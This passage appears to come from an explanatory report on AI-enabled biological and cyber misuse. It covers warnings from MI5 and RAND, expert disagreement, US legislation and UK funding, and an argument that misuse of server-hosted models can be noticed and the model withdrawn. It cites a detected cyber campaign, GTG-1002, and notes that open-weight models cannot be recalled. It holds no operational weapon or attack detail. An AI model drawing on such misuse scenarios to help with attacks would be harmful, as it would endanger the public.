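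Ken McCallum, head of the British intelligence service MI5, has warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to get biological weapons, or even generate unknown pathogens, according to Digi24. Sella Nevo of RAND told Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast AI's biological abilities will advance, but that there is still time to build preventive measures. His colleague Steph Guerra discusses using several layers of protection in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), whose host calls AI-designed viruses a "powerful warning sign". All of them make a case for preparing before an attack, and that case doesn't depend on biology being the more urgent danger today.

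Biology experts disagree about who would benefit most from AI. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told *The Guardian* that AI could amplify the skills of researchers who are already experts. On that view, states and well-equipped laboratories are a more immediate concern than the novices on whom the 2023 Senate hearing mainly focused. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese edition of its coverage, reports that many scientists think current safeguards are sufficient.

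Others address both risks. Josh Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA check models for both dangers in the same review, MeriTalk reports. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Narayan speaking of threats "from cyber attacks to biological risks" when he announced the British funding. Governments can reasonably work on both, because the work mostly needs different people. A biologist who screens DNA orders could not easily switch to repairing PHP, so neglecting one risk would free few specialists for the other.

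A more skeptical view is that both kinds of misuse are relatively minor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues this for models that stay on a company's servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed it on a large scale, and the company could then withdraw the model. This fairly describes GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected after a handful of successful break-ins. The argument is less reassuring for a contagious pathogen, since the first successful attempt might already cause harm on a large scale. It also does not apply to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which a developer cannot withdraw.
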